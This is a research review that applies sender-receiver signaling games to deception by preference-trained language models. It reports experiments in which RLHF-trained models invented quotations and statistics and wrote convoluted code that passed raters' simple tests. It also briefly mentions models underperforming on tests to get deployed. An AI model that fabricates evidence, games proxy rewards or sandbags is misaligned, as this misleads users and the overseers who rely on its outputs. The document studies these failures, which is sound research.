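# Measuring deception in preference-trained language models with sender-receiver signaling games

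## Preference training and sender-receiver games: the background

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers adjust it to give answers that people like better. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Sender-receiver games, which come from philosophy and game theory, are small mathematical models of communication. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal has to act on it. Philosophers, following biologists who study animals, have used these games to define deception without referring to what the deceiver has in mind.

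Human raters can approve wrong answers, so RLHF, which rewards approval, may also reward whatever makes wrong answers look right. To determine whether this is deception in the signaling theory sense, researchers need to match the parts of a sender-receiver game to things they can measure.

### How RLHF works

After its initial training on web text, a language model can only continue a text. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives such a model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the calendar. A model that has gone through the later stages of training names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Developers call these later stages post-training, which includes RLHF.

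Most later recipes for preference training descend from the one in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors as labelers. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Labelers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

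The team trained a reward model on these comparisons. The model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. If two answers differ in score by *d*, the model in effect gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)) that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring one. This probability is 50% for a gap of zero and about 73% for a gap of one point. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

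In the last step, the language model answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score well. The policy is the language model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty from the score, which grows as the policy moves further from the supervised fine-tuned model. The score only approximates people's judgments, so without the penalty the policy may learn to produce answers that score highly but that nobody would want.

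No human reads the answers during this last step. Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected were between answers from the supervised models, so the labelers had mostly judged answers from models that had not yet gone through this step. Developers can narrow this gap, but not close it, by repeating the cycle with new comparisons. The process is also noisy. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose comparisons were not in their training data about 70% of the time.

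This does not mean that RLHF makes models less truthful in every respect. On tasks where the answer should have used only text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training has also changed since 2022. Lambert describes current practice as many rounds of several methods, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. He says RLHF is used mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

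### Correctness, approval and the proxy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward measures what the developers really want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the judgment a person with limited time makes of the answer. The proxy reward is the automatic score that training raises. Developers build it to resemble the human reward because asking a person every time would cost too much.

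Their programming task shows how much correctness, human reward and proxy reward can differ. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for its problem, an average of 34. The human reward was a rater's verdict after at most ten minutes with the program. The team observed that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the proxy, which served as the training signal, rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The proxy correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one human's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63), while actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

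A policy can exploit a proxy without fooling anybody. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizer that scored high on ROUGE, an automatic metric, with barely readable text that any reader would reject. A policy misleads the human only if the proxy and the human share a weakness. If raters give too much credit to confident rhetoric, a reward model fitted to their choices may also score rhetoric highly, and a policy trained on that score will produce more of it, whether its answers are right or wrong. Wen and colleagues call the result U-Sophistry (the U stands for "unintended") and looked for it in experiments with paid raters.

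### The sender-receiver game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced sender-receiver games in 1969. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, describes the simplest kind. Nature, or chance, picks a state of the world. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Both then receive a payoff that depends on the state and the act. In Lewis's version, their interests coincide. Each state has one correct act, and *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* sets the payoff to each player at 1 for that act and 0 for any other.

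The signals mean nothing at first. With two states and two signals, either signal can come to mean either state, and both arrangements work equally well. Skyrms's learners settle on one of them by drawing colored balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, and the receiver has one for each signal. Each draws a ball to decide what to do, and after a success each returns the ball to its urn with an extra one of the same color. This process provably ends in perfect communication with probability one, even though neither player has a plan or any idea of the other.

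In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Don Fallis and Peter Lewis analyze games in which the best act for the sender is not the best act for the receiver. This is the case that matters for RLHF, and a small example with invented numbers shows how such a game works.

Suppose the state is whether a model's answer to a hard question is right or wrong, and each has a prior probability of 0.5. The sender attaches a polished argument to 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a plain argument to the rest. The receiver gains 1 by accepting a right answer, loses 2 by accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 by rejecting either. The sender gets 1 whenever the receiver accepts.

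Before any signal arrives, accepting has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the receiver should reject. A polished argument accompanies a right answer in 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of all cases and a wrong answer in 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. After a polished argument, the receiver's credence (its degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the answer is right rises to 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Accepting then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the receiver accepts. After a plain argument, the credence falls to 0.2 and the receiver rejects.

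If the sender attaches the polished argument to 60% of wrong answers instead of 20%, with everything else unchanged, a receiver that knows this has a credence of 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57, that an answer with the polished argument is correct. Accepting has a positive expected payoff only when that credence is above two-thirds, so this receiver rejects every answer and the sender's payoff is zero. A receiver that still assumes the 20% rate has a credence of 0.8 and keeps accepting answers with the polished argument. The sender's acceptances then rise from 50% of questions to 70%, and the receiver's average payoff per question falls from +0.2 to −0.2.

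So the outcome depends on whether the receiver has adapted to the sender's current strategy. Fallis and Lewis assume in their examples that it has, though they add that the framework does not require this. A rater who sees a newly trained model for the first time may well not have adapted to its strategy.

### Who plays which part

The table sets the game beside preference training.

| Part in the game | What could fill it | How settled |
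|---|---|---|
| State | Whether the answer is right, or which of several answers is true | Disputed: somebody has to choose the list of states |
| Sender | The language model, seen as a policy | Easy |
| Sender's view of the state | Whatever in the model tracks correctness, if anything does | Disputed |
| Signal | The answer with its argument or code | Easy |
| Receiver | Reward model, human rater or end user | Three candidates, with different properties |
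| Receiver's probabilities | A rater's stated confidence, or something derived from a score | Disputed |
| Act | Giving a score, accepting or rejecting, relying on the answer | Easy |
| Receiver's payoff | A rater's bonus, a user's gain or loss | Easy for a paid rater, obscure for a reward model |
| Sender's payoff | Reward during training | Easy in training, disputed after it |

The parts of a sender-receiver game are much easier to identify when experimenters write the game themselves. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 language models play two-player games for points. In the basic setup, the model picked option A or B and then wrote a message to the other player, who had not yet moved. The state was the model's own choice, which was in its context, and the prompt stated the payoffs. RLHF has no such payoff table. Researchers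 have to infer the parts of the game from a training process designed for another purpose, and what they infer depends on whom they treat as the receiver.

During training, the receiver is the reward model. Its act is to assign a score, which is used directly to update the policy, so no other receiver affects the sender's payoff as directly. The difference between two scores converts into the probability that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other, not the probability that an answer is right. The reward model also loses nothing by scoring a wrong answer highly.

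The human rater during evaluation looks much more like the receiver in the textbook game. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, raters stated how confident they were that the answer was correct, accepted it if their confidence was above 50%, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. These roughly correspond to the receiver's credence, act and payoff. However, the verdicts did not change the policy, which is the sender, because they came after training had finished. Skyrms describes a network with this structure, in which an eavesdropper listens in on a game between two players and its act has consequences only for itself.

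The end user has the most at stake, and researchers usually know least about them. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labelers had not written the users' prompts and could have misread what the users wanted. Normally nobody records the user's credence or whether the user acted on the answer. The sender's payoff is also indirect. In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) count continued usage and positive evaluations as possible benefits to a model. These clearly benefit the company that sells the model, but they benefit the policy only if they feed into training.

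### Why leave intention out

In ordinary speech, and in most philosophy, to deceive is to make somebody believe something false on purpose. People who study trained systems have a practical reason to leave purpose out of the definition, because they have no agreed way to check for it. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted to measure honesty, which would mean comparing a model's output with its beliefs. They could not infer its beliefs, so they measured the truth of its statements instead. Taylor and Bergen note that researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models at all, and they compare their position to that of biologists watching animals.

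Biologists had already replaced the intention condition in the traditional definition of deception with the condition that the sender benefits from sending the misleading signal. As Fallis and Lewis explain, either condition separates deception from cases where somebody is misled by accident. If misleading signals benefit the sender, some mechanism, such as natural selection, keeps reinforcing them, so their recurrence is not accidental. This can happen even when the sender, such as a firefly signaling to its prey, has no theory of the receiver's mind.

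*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* groups evolution, learning and rational choice together as processes in which the consequences of behavior feed back and reshape the rules behind it. RLHF is also such a process, since it trains a model on a reward model's scores. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an early application of the biologists' definition to language models, notes that evolutionary fitness is hard to measure, whereas developers set an AI system's objective and can check its loss or reward. The paper also uses the benefit condition to separate deception from error, classing an untrue statement that gains the system nothing as a mistake. This distinction is useful because developers may be able to remove a reward for misleading people even if they cannot remove every cause of error.

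*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) borrows a scale from animal research that runs from passive deception, such as a stick insect's camouflage, through conditioned deception, such as a dog repeating a trick because it has worked before, to complex or tactical deception. The paper focuses on detecting only the last kind, because the dangers it addresses generally involve strategy, such as a model underperforming on a test so that its developers will deploy it. Misleading answers that RLHF has reinforced could be conditioned deception, so a detector built for strategic deception might miss them.

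The definition in *AI Deception* doesn't mention intent, but applying it to a language model still requires establishing what the model believes. This is because one of its conditions is that the receiver's belief differs from the signaler's belief, which may itself be false. The signaling-game definitions instead compare the receiver's probabilities with the true state, which a researcher can look up for a benchmark question with a known answer.

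## When a signal counts as misleading: the formal measures

A signal can mislead a receiver without giving it a false belief. If a rater's credence in a wrong answer rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the rater is further from the truth but may still be undecided. The formal definitions cover such cases because they are based on shifts in probability. Most of them derive from a test that Brian Skyrms published in *Signals* (2010).

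### Skyrms's test

Under this test, which Fallis and Lewis quote, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the state in which the sender sends it, or if it raises the probability of any other state. Misinformation counts as deception if the sender sends it systematically and benefits from it at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis give the example of a big bet in poker. It may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it can create enough doubt to make the opponent fold.

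Skyrms measures each shift on a logarithmic scale. In the notation of *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, the information that a signal *M* carries about a state *S* is

log₂( P(*S* | *M*) / P(*S*) )

where P(*S*) is the probability of the state before the signal and P(*S* | *M*) is its probability after it. The unit is the bit. A signal that doubles a state's probability carries +1 bit about it, and a signal that halves the probability carries −1 bit. The signal's informational content is the list of these numbers, one for each state. If two states start out equally likely and a signal moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, its content is (+0.85, −2.32).

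Skyrms also measures the quantity of information in a signal with a single number, the average of the numbers in the list weighted by the probabilities after the signal. Here it is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. This average is never negative and is the same whichever state is true. It measures how far the probabilities moved, so a badly misleading signal can score as high as a very helpful one.

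To tell whether the probabilities moved toward the truth, a researcher has to know which state is true. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the receiver assigns to that state. It is 0 when the receiver is certain of the true state, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. The change in the log score is the entry for the true state in Skyrms's list.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer. A rater's credence that the answer is wrong is 1/2 before reading the model's argument and 1/4 afterwards. The argument lowers the rater's log score by 1 bit, from log₂(1/2) = −1 to log₂(1/4) = −2. A fall in credence from 0.02 to 0.01 would also lower the score by 1 bit, because the change in log score depends on the ratio of the two credences. This matters when raters start from very different credences.

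### The three cups

Fallis and Lewis think the second half of Skyrms's test is wrong. In their counterexample, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and shows a spectator that the third is empty. The spectator's probabilities for the three cups move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the first cup, the probability of a false state (that it is under the second) has gone up, so Skyrms's test classifies what the spectator saw as misinformation. But the spectator has learned something true and has not been misled.

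A signal also fails the test whenever it rules out one false state and leaves at least one other possible. Suppose a rater thinks the four options of a multiple-choice question are equally likely, and a model correctly explains why option D is impossible. The rater's credence in each remaining option rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Two of those options are wrong, so the explanation has raised the rater's credence in false answers and fails the test, as would many other partly helpful answers.

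The test also gives strange results for sequences of signals. Suppose the first of three states is true and each state starts with a probability of 1/3. A signal that moves the probabilities to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) counts as misleading because the second state becomes more probable. A second signal then counts as misleading whether it moves the probabilities back to 1/3 each or on to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), because either change makes the third state more probable. Yet a single signal that moved the probabilities directly from 1/3 each to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) would not count as misleading, even though the two signals that together produce the same change both do.

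Skyrms's main example of deception turns out to have the structure of the cups. The game has three equally likely states and three acts, with these payoffs (the sender's first, then the receiver's):

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In states 1 and 2 the sender wants act 3, which is only the receiver's second choice, so the sender uses one signal for both states and another for state 3. After the shared signal the receiver's probabilities are (1/2, 1/2, 0), and act 3 is the safe choice. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* classes this as strategic withholding of information, which it considers quite distinct from deception. Skyrms had used a variant of the game to argue against Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. Fallis and Lewis reply that the variant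 contains no deception, because every signal in it makes the receiver's probabilities more accurate.

### Less accurate by which measure?

Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. Apart from the log score, the most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and the truth (1 for the true state, 0 for the others), so lower is better. In the cups example, the Brier score improves from 0.67 to 0.50, and the log score improves by 0.58 bits. According to Fallis and Lewis, the spectator's probabilities become more accurate on every measure that formal epistemologists have proposed.

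They also show that the payoffs in the table allow real deception. Suppose the sender sends signal 1 in 7/9 of state-1 cases and 2/9 of state-2 cases, sends signal 2 in the other cases of those two states, and keeps signal 3 for state 3. When signal 1 arrives in state 2, the receiver's probabilities for the three states become (7/9, 2/9, 0). The probability of the true state has dropped from 1/3 to 2/9, but the signal has also ruled out state 3, which is a gain.

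To weigh the loss against the gain, Fallis and Lewis compare both distributions with (2/3, 1/3, 0). That distribution is no more accurate than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), since it gives the truth the same probability and puts the rest on one falsehood. And (7/9, 2/9, 0) is clearly worse than (2/3, 1/3, 0), because it moves some probability from the truth to a falsehood. The signal is therefore misleading, and it lowers the log score by 0.58 bits and worsens the Brier score from 0.67 to 1.21.

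The measures can conflict. Suppose a receiver assigns probability 1/9 to the truth and 4/9 to each of two falsehoods, then learns that one falsehood is impossible. The probability of the truth rises to 1/5, a gain of 0.85 bits, but the Brier score worsens from 1.19 to 1.28 because the surviving falsehood now has probability 4/5. Fallis and Lewis use such cases to argue that the Brier score is not a good measure of accuracy. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, calls their conclusions "somewhat hasty". *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* replies that their argument leaves out how close a falsehood is to the truth, and recommends scores that weight falsehoods by that closeness.

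The log score can also improve when a signal sends the receiver the wrong way. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* uses it as the test of a misleading signal, and a commenter objected with a counterexample. Somebody is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two-thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and the rest try to hinder the search by pointing in the opposite direction. The seeker knows all this. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's credence in south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so the seeker walks directly away from the object. But credence in north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3, because the witness might be lying. The log score therefore improves by 0.42 bits. The Brier score, which also depends on the credence in south, worsens from 0.75 to 0.89.

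Neither score accounts for what the receiver will do with its probabilities. *Deception as Cooperation* (Martínez, 2019) suggests that a distorted picture of the payoffs may matter more to a receiver than one of the probabilities. The seeker's story supports this, since south is the worst direction in which to be wrong.

Fallis and Lewis concede that their concept "may be quite difficult to operationalize". Without an agreed measure of accuracy, they cannot give necessary and sufficient conditions for a signal to mislead, and they see a similar gap in the tests of sender benefit. They add that the measures will usually agree. When the only states are "the answer is right" and "the answer is wrong", the measures always agree on the direction of the change, because one probability can rise only if the other falls. The choice of measure then affects only the size of the change. With three or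 more states, it can also affect whether a signal counts as misleading, so an experimenter should choose the measure before seeing the data.

### Whose probabilities?

Skyrms wanted a theory that would also apply to senders and receivers with no mental life, such as bacteria, so he wrote about the probabilities of states without requiring anyone to hold them as beliefs. This leaves two ways to read "the receiver's probabilities".

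On the frequency reading, they follow from how often the sender sends the signal in each state. If P(*M* | *S*) is the share of cases in state *S* in which the sender sends *M*, then

P(*S* | *M*) = P(*S*) × P(*M* | *S*) / P(*M*)

where P(*M*) is how often the sender sends the signal overall. On the credence reading, they are the degrees of belief that an actual receiver holds. The two readings coincide if the receiver knows the sender's strategy and reasons correctly. Fallis and Lewis note that their probabilities may not be the receiver's credences.

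*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* has an example in which the frequency and credence readings give different results. A firefly approaches a new patch of forest that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes a mate certain. Then predators begin to copy the flash. A firefly that has not adapted still becomes certain of a mate, so when a predator is present, its credence in the truth drops from 1/6 to 0. But once every predator flashes, the frequencies imply a probability of 1/3 for a predator after a flash, which is double the starting value. When a predator flashes, the log probability of a predator therefore rises by 1 bit on the frequency reading and falls to minus infinity on the credence reading.

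The earlier example of polished arguments shows the same split for a language model. Half of the model's answers are wrong, and it attaches a polished argument to 80% of the right ones. The table gives the probability that an answer with a polished argument is wrong, as the share of wrong answers that get one increases. The last two columns are for a rater who learned the model's behavior when that share was 20% and has not adapted since. The changes shown are changes in the log score when the answer is wrong.

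| Wrong answers with polished argument | Probability of "wrong", from frequencies | Change in bits | Unadapted rater's credence in "wrong" | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −1.32 | 0.20 | −1.32 |
| 60% | 0.43 | −0.22 | 0.20 | −1.32 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | −1.32 |
| 100% | 0.56 | +0.15 | 0.20 | −1.32 |

The first row shows that particular signals can mislead even a fully adapted receiver. On the frequency reading, the lower rows look perverse for a study of raters, because each polished argument becomes less misleading as the model polishes more of its wrong answers. When it polishes 80% of them, polish is no evidence either way, so on this reading it misleads nobody, however many raters it persuades. When it polishes all of them, polish is evidence that the answer is wrong.

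The credence reading is more useful when raters first meet a newly trained model, because they have had little chance to learn the new frequencies. The frequency reading is also hard to apply to language models because it needs a signal that recurs. A model rarely writes exactly the same answer twice, so a researcher would first have to sort answers into types such as "polished" and "plain".

Fallis and Lewis accept that, on the frequency reading, a predatory firefly's flash is sneaky but not deceptive once the prey has adapted. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, avoid this conclusion by separating what a signal means from the information it carries. They take its meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. The flash means "receptive female" because of how it works between mates, so a predator's flash is false however common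 such predators become. This gives researchers a test of whether a signal is false, but they would still need the receiver's probabilities to measure how much the signal changed those probabilities.

### Uses that would undermine the signal

As Fallis and Lewis report, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith counts uses of a signal as deceptive when they would undermine the arrangement between sender and receiver if they became more common. This criterion does not use accuracy. He calls these uses non-maintaining, and calls uses that help keep the arrangement stable maintaining.

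Fallis and Lewis turn this into a procedure. It starts with a signal, a state in which the sender sends it, and the receiver's current response, then increases how often the sender sends the signal in that state. If at some point the receiver would do better with a different response, that use of the signal is non-maintaining.

We can apply this procedure to the polished arguments. With the payoffs in that example, the receiver should accept an answer only if its credence that the answer is right exceeds two-thirds. The credence falls to two-thirds when 40% of wrong answers are polished, and if more are polished, the receiver does better to reject. Polishing wrong answers is therefore a non-maintaining use, while polishing right answers is a maintaining use because more of it only makes acceptance safer. Both classifications seem correct, and neither requires choosing between the log score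 and the Brier score.

The criterion fails in other games, and Fallis and Lewis find errors in both directions in the mixed strategy described above. Signal 1 misleads the receiver when the sender uses it in state 2. But even if the sender used it in every state-2 case, act 3 would still be the receiver's best response, with an expected payoff of 8, so this use is maintaining even though it deceives. Sending signal 2 in state 2 raises the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 7/9 and does not mislead the receiver. This honest use is non-maintaining, because if the sender used signal 2 in more than 8/9 of state-2 cases, the receiver would become confident enough to switch to act 2.

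An earlier paper by Martínez, *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015), also argues against Godfrey-Smith, using games in which deceptive signals can be as frequent as one likes without destroying the flow of information. Fallis and Lewis agree with the paper's conclusion but dispute one of its examples, because they think the deceptive use in it is non-maintaining.

The criterion can still warn us that a signal may be unstable. If polishing wrong answers is a non-maintaining use, raters who learn about it should eventually stop trusting polish, which would also make it less useful to them on right answers.

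### Misleading signals in a fair arrangement

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez keeps Skyrms's definition but questions what follows when a signal meets it. He treats sender and receiver as partners who build a communication channel together but disagree about which errors matter most. A compromise between them may require some misleading signals.

Martínez's example uses the payoffs in the table of states and acts. The best arrangement for the sender gives the sender an average of 10 and the receiver 8.67. The best one for the receiver gives the sender 4.67 and the receiver 10. Martínez constructs an arrangement exactly halfway between the two, which gives the sender 7.33 and the receiver 9.33. Both do much better than they would without signals. In that case the receiver would always choose act 2, and the sender would average 4 and the receiver 6.67.

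In the halfway arrangement, the sender uses signal 3 in 70% of state-1 cases and 30% of state-2 cases, and the receiver responds with act 3. After signal 3, the probabilities of the three states are (0.7, 0.3, 0). If the true state is state 2, its probability has fallen from 1/3 to 0.3, a loss of 0.15 bits. The Brier score worsens by 0.31, so the signal also misleads by Fallis and Lewis's standard. Act 3 gives the sender 10 and the receiver 8. A receiver who knew the state would have chosen act 2, which gives the sender 2 and the receiver 10. The signal therefore meets every condition in Skyrms's definition, even though this arrangement is about as fair as the game allows.

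The halfway arrangement is not an equilibrium, a weakness of the example that Martínez acknowledges. The sender could gain by using signal 3 more often, so something outside the game has to maintain the compromise. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* accepts that senders and receivers have different interests in what gets communicated, but still aims to distinguish signals optimized to reflect the world from signals optimized to control what others do.

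The objection matters for preference training because developers choose the reward, and so can keep a model in an arrangement it would not settle into by itself. A trained model might mislead raters with some of its answers and still leave them better informed, and with a higher payoff, over all its answers. Showing that particular answers meet the definition of deception would not rule this out. A researcher would have to add up the raters' gains and losses over the right answers as well as the wrong ones.

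### What an experimenter has to supply

The three criteria need different data. McWhirter's proposal compares a sender with the average sender in a population, so it would also need data on other senders.

| Quantity | Skyrms's test | Fallis and Lewis's repair | Godfrey-Smith's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of states, and the true state for each answer | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The receiver's probabilities before the signal | Needed | Needed | Needed, as frequencies of the states |
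| The receiver's probabilities after the signal, from frequencies or from stated credences | Needed | Needed | Needed for higher rates of use as well as the current one |
| A measure of accuracy | Not needed | Needed; can change the verdict with three or more states | Not needed |
| How often the sender sends the signal in each state | Needed, to show that the misinformation is systematic | Needed for the frequency reading | Needed |
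| The sender's payoff, and a baseline for comparison | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| The receiver's payoff for each act in each state | Needed | Not needed to show that a signal misleads | Needed |

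## Human studies of false acceptance before and after preference training

Applying any of these criteria to a language model requires checkable answers and a record of how people responded to them. Wen and colleagues collected both for the same models before and after RLHF, and found that raters accepted many more wrong answers after training. Three other researchers later reran part of the training and argued that faults in the setup had produced much of the effect. Their challenge concerns what caused the models' behavior and doesn't address how the raters responded to the answers.

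### Tasks, models and raters

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). Wen and colleagues reduced each question's four options to the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes from human annotators. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems that the model had to solve by writing Python programs.

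For question answering, the team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 sample solutions. These fine-tuned models were the reference policies, which the team then trained further with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

Each of these three training runs used a different reward. One question-answering run used a task-specific reward model trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The other used a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and choose the better one. The programming run used the proxy based on the two simplest tests instead of a learned reward model.

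The team hired 45people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers. It tested each of them on ten arguments and dismissed those with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model said. The remaining 35 were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. To judge the programs, the team hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10 after dismissing those who cheated or were careless.

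Raters had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. This was far too little time to read the whole passage, so they had to search it for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument. They had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice.

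Each comparison used 250 questions. Both policies were right on 100 of them, both were wrong on another 100, and only one was right on the remaining 50. The team reweighted the verdicts so that approval, correctness and error rates would reflect the models' normal mix of answers. They calculated the false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that raters judge correct) only on the questions both policies got wrong.

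This restriction makes the question-answering comparison unusually well controlled. Because each question has only two options, two policies that are both wrong must have picked the same option. Raters therefore saw the same question and the same wrong answer in both conditions, and only the argument differed. The programming comparison is less controlled because two wrong programs can fail in different ways.

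### What the raters accepted

| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
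| p-value for the rise in error rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Wen and colleagues describe the change in correctness as small in all three runs. In the run with the general reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points (their opening figure). So the models gained approval without getting better at the tasks.

The table's approval and error rates can be combined to work out how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers, because accepting a wrong answer raises both rates, while accepting a right answer raises approval and lowers error. In the run with the general reward model, accepted wrong answers grew by 9.3 percentage points as a share of all answers, and accepted right answers by only 0.1. If correctness stayed constant in the programming run, nearly all of its extra approval also went to wrong programs. On the same assumption, raters in the task-specific run accepted about 11 points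 more wrong answers and about 5 points fewer right ones, again as shares of all answers. Their error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin toss would give, although part of this may come from counting "unsure" verdicts as rejections.

The p-values come from paired t-tests that compare each rater's error rate on the two policies, which addresses the worry that a few gullible raters produced the result. The programming test had only ten raters, and its p-value was just under 0.05. These tests concern the overall error rate, not the false-acceptance rate, which rests on about 100 questions in each comparison. If each output received one verdict, the 95% margin for each rise in false acceptance is roughly 13 points either way. All three rises are larger than that, but their size remains quite uncertain. The noise also shows in the untrained reference policy, whose false-acceptance rate was 41.0%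 on one sample of questions and 46.7% on the other.

In the programming task, raters seem to have tried harder on programs from the trained model than on those from the reference policy, so reduced effort probably doesn't explain their additional mistakes. They spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, compared with 540 on the reference policy's, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Time spent is a less informative measure of effort for question answering, because raters used the full three minutes in both conditions.

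Another run, which rewarded true correctness instead of a proxy, raised false acceptance much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the larger increase, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What the misleading outputs looked like

Both the reference policy and the trained models made up evidence, but the trained models did it better. In one example, both models defended the wrong answer to a question about moving funds toward open-access journals. The trained model's argument contained invented quotations with named researchers, years and sums of money. The rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

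Arguments from the reference policy often had noticeable flaws. One switched from supporting option A to supporting option B, and the rater noticed. After training, the arguments tended to support one option throughout, and any faulty causal inferences were harder to spot. The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, so even a rater who checked the quotations could be misled.

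In the programming task, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from the reference policy typically failed the first one. Raters wrote no tests during training, so the model had not seen these. But it had been rewarded for passing simple tests, and the raters' tests were also simple.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and more tangled branches and loops. In one pair, the reference policy's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's program passed 32.6%. The rater read the better program, saw that it omitted a condition, and rejected it. The rater could not follow the worse program, so they wrote three tests for it and accepted it when it passed all three.

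Raters also often began by looking for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, a shortcut that training made less useful. In a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema-goers, the reference policy's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and the rater caught the error. The trained model's wrong program had no such line and passed five tests, and the rater accepted it.

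The team chose these examples from raters' written explanations to illustrate the patterns. It measured only the programming patterns, using helper functions and code complexity. For question answering, there is no count of how often fabricated evidence misled raters and how often smoother logic did.

### The missing stories

Wen and colleagues described their setup as a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with studies in which researchers deliberately induced misleading behavior. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They were rerunning the study's code, intending to build on it, and became suspicious when their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The fine-tuned reference model that the original team released already answered B 88.5% of the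 time.

They traced this to the length of the input. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 86–88% of cases. It could answer 92–95% of the questions from the full stories, so its judgments are probably good enough for an estimate.

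The reward model had even less information. Its input included the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the stories. Neither reward model could check a quotation against the story or use the story to determine which option was right, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded.

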